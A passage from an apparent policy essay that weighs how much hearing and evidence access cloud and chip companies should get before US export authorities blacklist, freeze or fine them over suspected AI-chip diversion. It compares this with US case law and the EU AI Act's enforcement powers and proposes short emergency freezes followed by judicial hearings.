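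One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. According to *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026), Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", denied diverting any restricted chips and promised to use every legal avenue.

A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on the Entity List. It can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. A listing has no expiry date, and BIS doesn't have to warn the company or hear from it before listing it. A listing can therefore last longer than a temporary denial order and give the company fewer formal chances to object.

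Seventeen months passed between the visit to Megaspeed and the listing. BIS could have used a few weeks to send the company the unclassified evidence against it and read the reply. The usual reason for secrecy, that a warning would let a smuggler act first, was weak once agents had questioned the chief executive. BIS might still have wanted to protect the criminal investigation, or to surprise the other six companies, about which less is public.

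NVIDIA cut the company off from direct sales in June 2025 without any legal procedure. A supplier may generally choose its customers, and NVIDIA acted within weeks of a government request for records. If officials rely on informal hints to suppliers, a right to a hearing before a formal order will give customers little protection. BIS should have to record any contact with a supplier about a named customer, so that an inspector can check whether the agency was avoiding its own procedure.

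### How much procedure a cloud company should get

American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much of a hearing the Constitution requires before the government takes something away. The test weighs the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how much extra procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of that procedure. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed his medical reports. The Supreme Court ruled that he didn't need an oral hearing before the benefits stopped, since he could have a full one later and receive back pay if he won.

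**The private interest.** Suppose a cloud company rents out 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each. It earns $480,000 a day, or about $86 million in 180 days. The chips would keep running after a complete cut-off, but customers may leave a provider that can't get repairs or new chips. Eldridge could recover his benefits, whereas a company that wins its appeal will probably get no compensation and may not get its customers back. But the Court has given most weight to people who need the money to live on, and a company's investors can bear a loss more easily.

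BIS may confuse two companies with similar names, or mistake a slow network for a missing chip. Such errors are quick to correct, because the owner can send invoices, serial numbers or live video from the racks the same day. The evidence is mostly documents, as it was in Eldridge's case, so a written reply to a neutral judge would catch many mistakes without a trial. Suspicions about who secretly controls a company are harder to resolve on paper, and some will rest on classified sources.

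The government's interest in acting without a prior hearing is strongest when chips are about to move. In the Super Micro case, billions of dollars' worth of servers allegedly went to China through a company in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026). If BIS had to wait for a hearing before stopping a shipment, the chips could be gone by the time it issued the order. Once the shipment is on hold, that reason for delaying a hearing no longer applies.

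A simple comparison helps with the question of what to do while a hearing is pending. Let *π* be the chance that the company really is diverting chips, *D* the harm that diversion does each day, and *C* the daily loss that a cut-off causes an innocent company. Cutting it off during the hearing is better than waiting if:

*π·D* > (1 − *π*)·*C*

With *π* = 0.3 and *C* = $480,000, the diversion has to cause more than $1.12 million of harm a day. The length of the hearing doesn't appear in the formula because both kinds of harm grow with it. But it matters a great deal to an innocent company, which loses about $10 million in three weeks and about $86 million in 180 days if a cut-off stops all its business.

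BIS can also reduce *C* by blocking only new chips. If that costs an innocent company $50,000 a day, the order makes sense once the harm exceeds about $117,000 a day. BIS has already treated new supplies and existing equipment separately. Its May 2026 guidance on chips for companies linked to China let genuine data-centre operators, until further notice, keep using and servicing the chips they already had, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. An emergency order should normally allow this too, unless BIS has evidence that the installed chips are about to disappear.

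### Seeing the evidence

A hearing is of little use to a company that doesn't know the evidence against it. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near airspace the US Navy used. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them. Ralls could present its own case but never saw the government's evidence.

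The federal appeals court in Washington held that the Constitution entitled Ralls to notice of the planned action, the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence. Ralls had no right to see classified material, and the court did not question the President's judgment about security. This modest right places little burden on the government. In a chip case, the government might have to hand over shipping records and location data but could keep an informer's report secret.

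Ralls owned property in the United States. A cloud company with American data centres could rely on the ruling if the government tried to take its chips, but a foreign company with no property or presence there may have no constitutional right to a hearing. It also has a weak claim to chips it has only ordered, because nobody has a general right to receive American exports. Megaspeed and Apex would probably face both problems, depending on what they own in America. Congress would have to pass a statute giving foreign companies a right to reply. It has a practical reason to do so, since buyers who fear being cut off by mistake may choose Chinese chips.

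The constitutional argument matters more in export cases than in most others, because BIS is exempt from most of the law that lets companies challenge unreasonable agency decisions.

### Fines and juries

A fine leaves time for a full hearing, and the main dispute in the United States is about who should hold that hearing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, fined the hedge-fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm $300,000 for fraud after a case before its own judge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he was entitled to a jury in a federal court, because the SEC's claim closely resembled an ordinary fraud lawsuit and the fine was meant to punish him.

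The Court limited that ruling on 4 June 2026 in a case about phone companies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) reports that the justices upheld the procedure by eight votes to one because they saw the orders as statements of the FCC's views, which did not yet oblige the companies to pay. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), an agency can assess a penalty without a jury if the duty to pay arises only after a completely new jury trial.

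Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the companies had paid because they believed, in good faith, that they had to. The FCC's orders did read like commands. The ruling therefore gives companies good legal protection, but it helps them less if they don't realise that they can refuse to pay and wait for the government to sue.

BIS's procedure looks more like the SEC's. BIS sends the company a charging letter, an administrative law judge holds a hearing and recommends a decision, and the Under Secretary issues the order. Export law guarantees this hearing but not a new jury trial before the company has to pay. The maximum penalty for each violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. For the 600 missing chips, at $30,000 each, the maximum would be $36 million.

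BIS has a better defence than the SEC had in *Jarkesy*. That decision still lets agencies decide cases about "public rights", and the Court's examples included immigration and tariffs, areas in which Congress has long controlled dealings with other countries. Export licensing fits that tradition, and no ordinary lawsuit closely resembles a charge of exporting without a licence. A company would reply that a $36 million penalty is a punishment whatever the subject, and that a charge of lying to BIS about the buyer looks much like fraud. BIS would probably win a case about a missing licence, but a case about false statements is harder to predict. Congress could remove the doubt by copying the FCC's procedure and requiring clear notice that the company need not pay before a trial.

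Stricter rules for fines could encourage officials to blacklist companies instead. *Jarkesy* concerned monetary penalties, so it doesn't clearly apply when an agency withdraws export privileges. If BIS had to persuade a jury before collecting $36 million but could blacklist the same company without giving it a hearing, officials would have a reason to blacklist even when a fine was more proportionate. Lasting cut-offs therefore need a hearing at least as serious as the one for fines.

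### The European Commission's powers over AI models

In the EU, the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, and a court can review its decisions afterwards. The Commission can demand documents from developers, test the models itself, and require a developer to fix, restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

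The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's powers to enforce them, including fines, took effect on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The enforcement powers cover developers but not the cloud companies that rent them chips, and they don't include dawn raids. The Commission can instead access a model through its ordinary online interface or ask for its source code.

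The Commission doesn't need a judge's approval for any of this. Before it imposes a fine, it must send its preliminary findings to the developer and let the developer respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. This review is much fuller than BIS's decisions usually get. However, a lawsuit doesn't automatically suspend the Commission's decision, and the court may take years to rule.

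For other measures, the Act borrows a rule from EU product-safety law. A company normally gets at least 10 working days to reply before the authority decides. In an urgent case, the authority can act at once, but it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review what it did. This would be a good rule for chip cut-offs if someone outside the agency carried out the review.

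### Short freezes, then hearings

In ordinary lawsuits, a US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it expires after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it, normally once and for no more than another 14. A 180-day BIS order lasts almost 13 times as long as the initial 14 days and doesn't require a judge.

Congress could adopt a similar limit for chips:

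| Action | Before BIS acts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Written purpose; a warrant in the US if the owner refuses entry | A court can annul the inspection and bar use of what it found |
| Emergency freeze, up to 14 days | A senior official approves it, with written reasons | A federal judge hears the company before any extension |
| Longer cut-off or Entity List entry | Unclassified evidence, time to reply and a hearing before a judge | Yearly review, with BIS having to justify keeping it |
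| Fine | Full hearing, with a jury available | Ordinary appeal |

In the Malaysian example, BIS could freeze new deliveries on the day the 600 chips stopped reporting. The owner would receive the location data and could show where the chips were. If a power failure had caused the outage, the freeze might end within two days. If the owner refused to let anyone count the chips, the judge could extend the freeze while BIS prepared its case for a longer one.

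Letting the administrative law judge decide would be easier, but it may not be constitutional. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Senate-confirmed officials must be able to review the decisions of patent judges, who work inside an agency. Commerce already uses a compromise for violations of its foreign boycott rules. The judge's decision in those cases becomes final unless someone appeals to the Under Secretary, according to a definition on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) website. Applying that rule to temporary denial orders would be an improvement, but BIS could still appeal to its own head, whereas a federal judge would be independent of the agency.

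BIS would object that smugglers would use hearings to delay enforcement, but they would gain little because the freeze would continue until the judge ruled. The objection is stronger for the Entity List, since a company that received notice of a planned listing could stockpile chips or pass its orders to a new shell company. BIS could prevent stockpiling by freezing new deliveries when it gives notice. The freeze would not stop the company from ordering through a shell company, but neither does a listing without notice, because the owners can set up a new company the next day.

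Classified evidence is harder to handle because the judge can read it but the company can't see or answer it. The Carter Page case showed how much judges can miss when they hear only the government's account. The judge could appoint a lawyer with a security clearance to challenge the evidence, as the surveillance court does with its outside advisers. But the lawyer couldn't ask the company about the details, so some errors would survive. A cut-off based mainly on classified evidence should therefore need renewal more often, perhaps every six months instead of every year.
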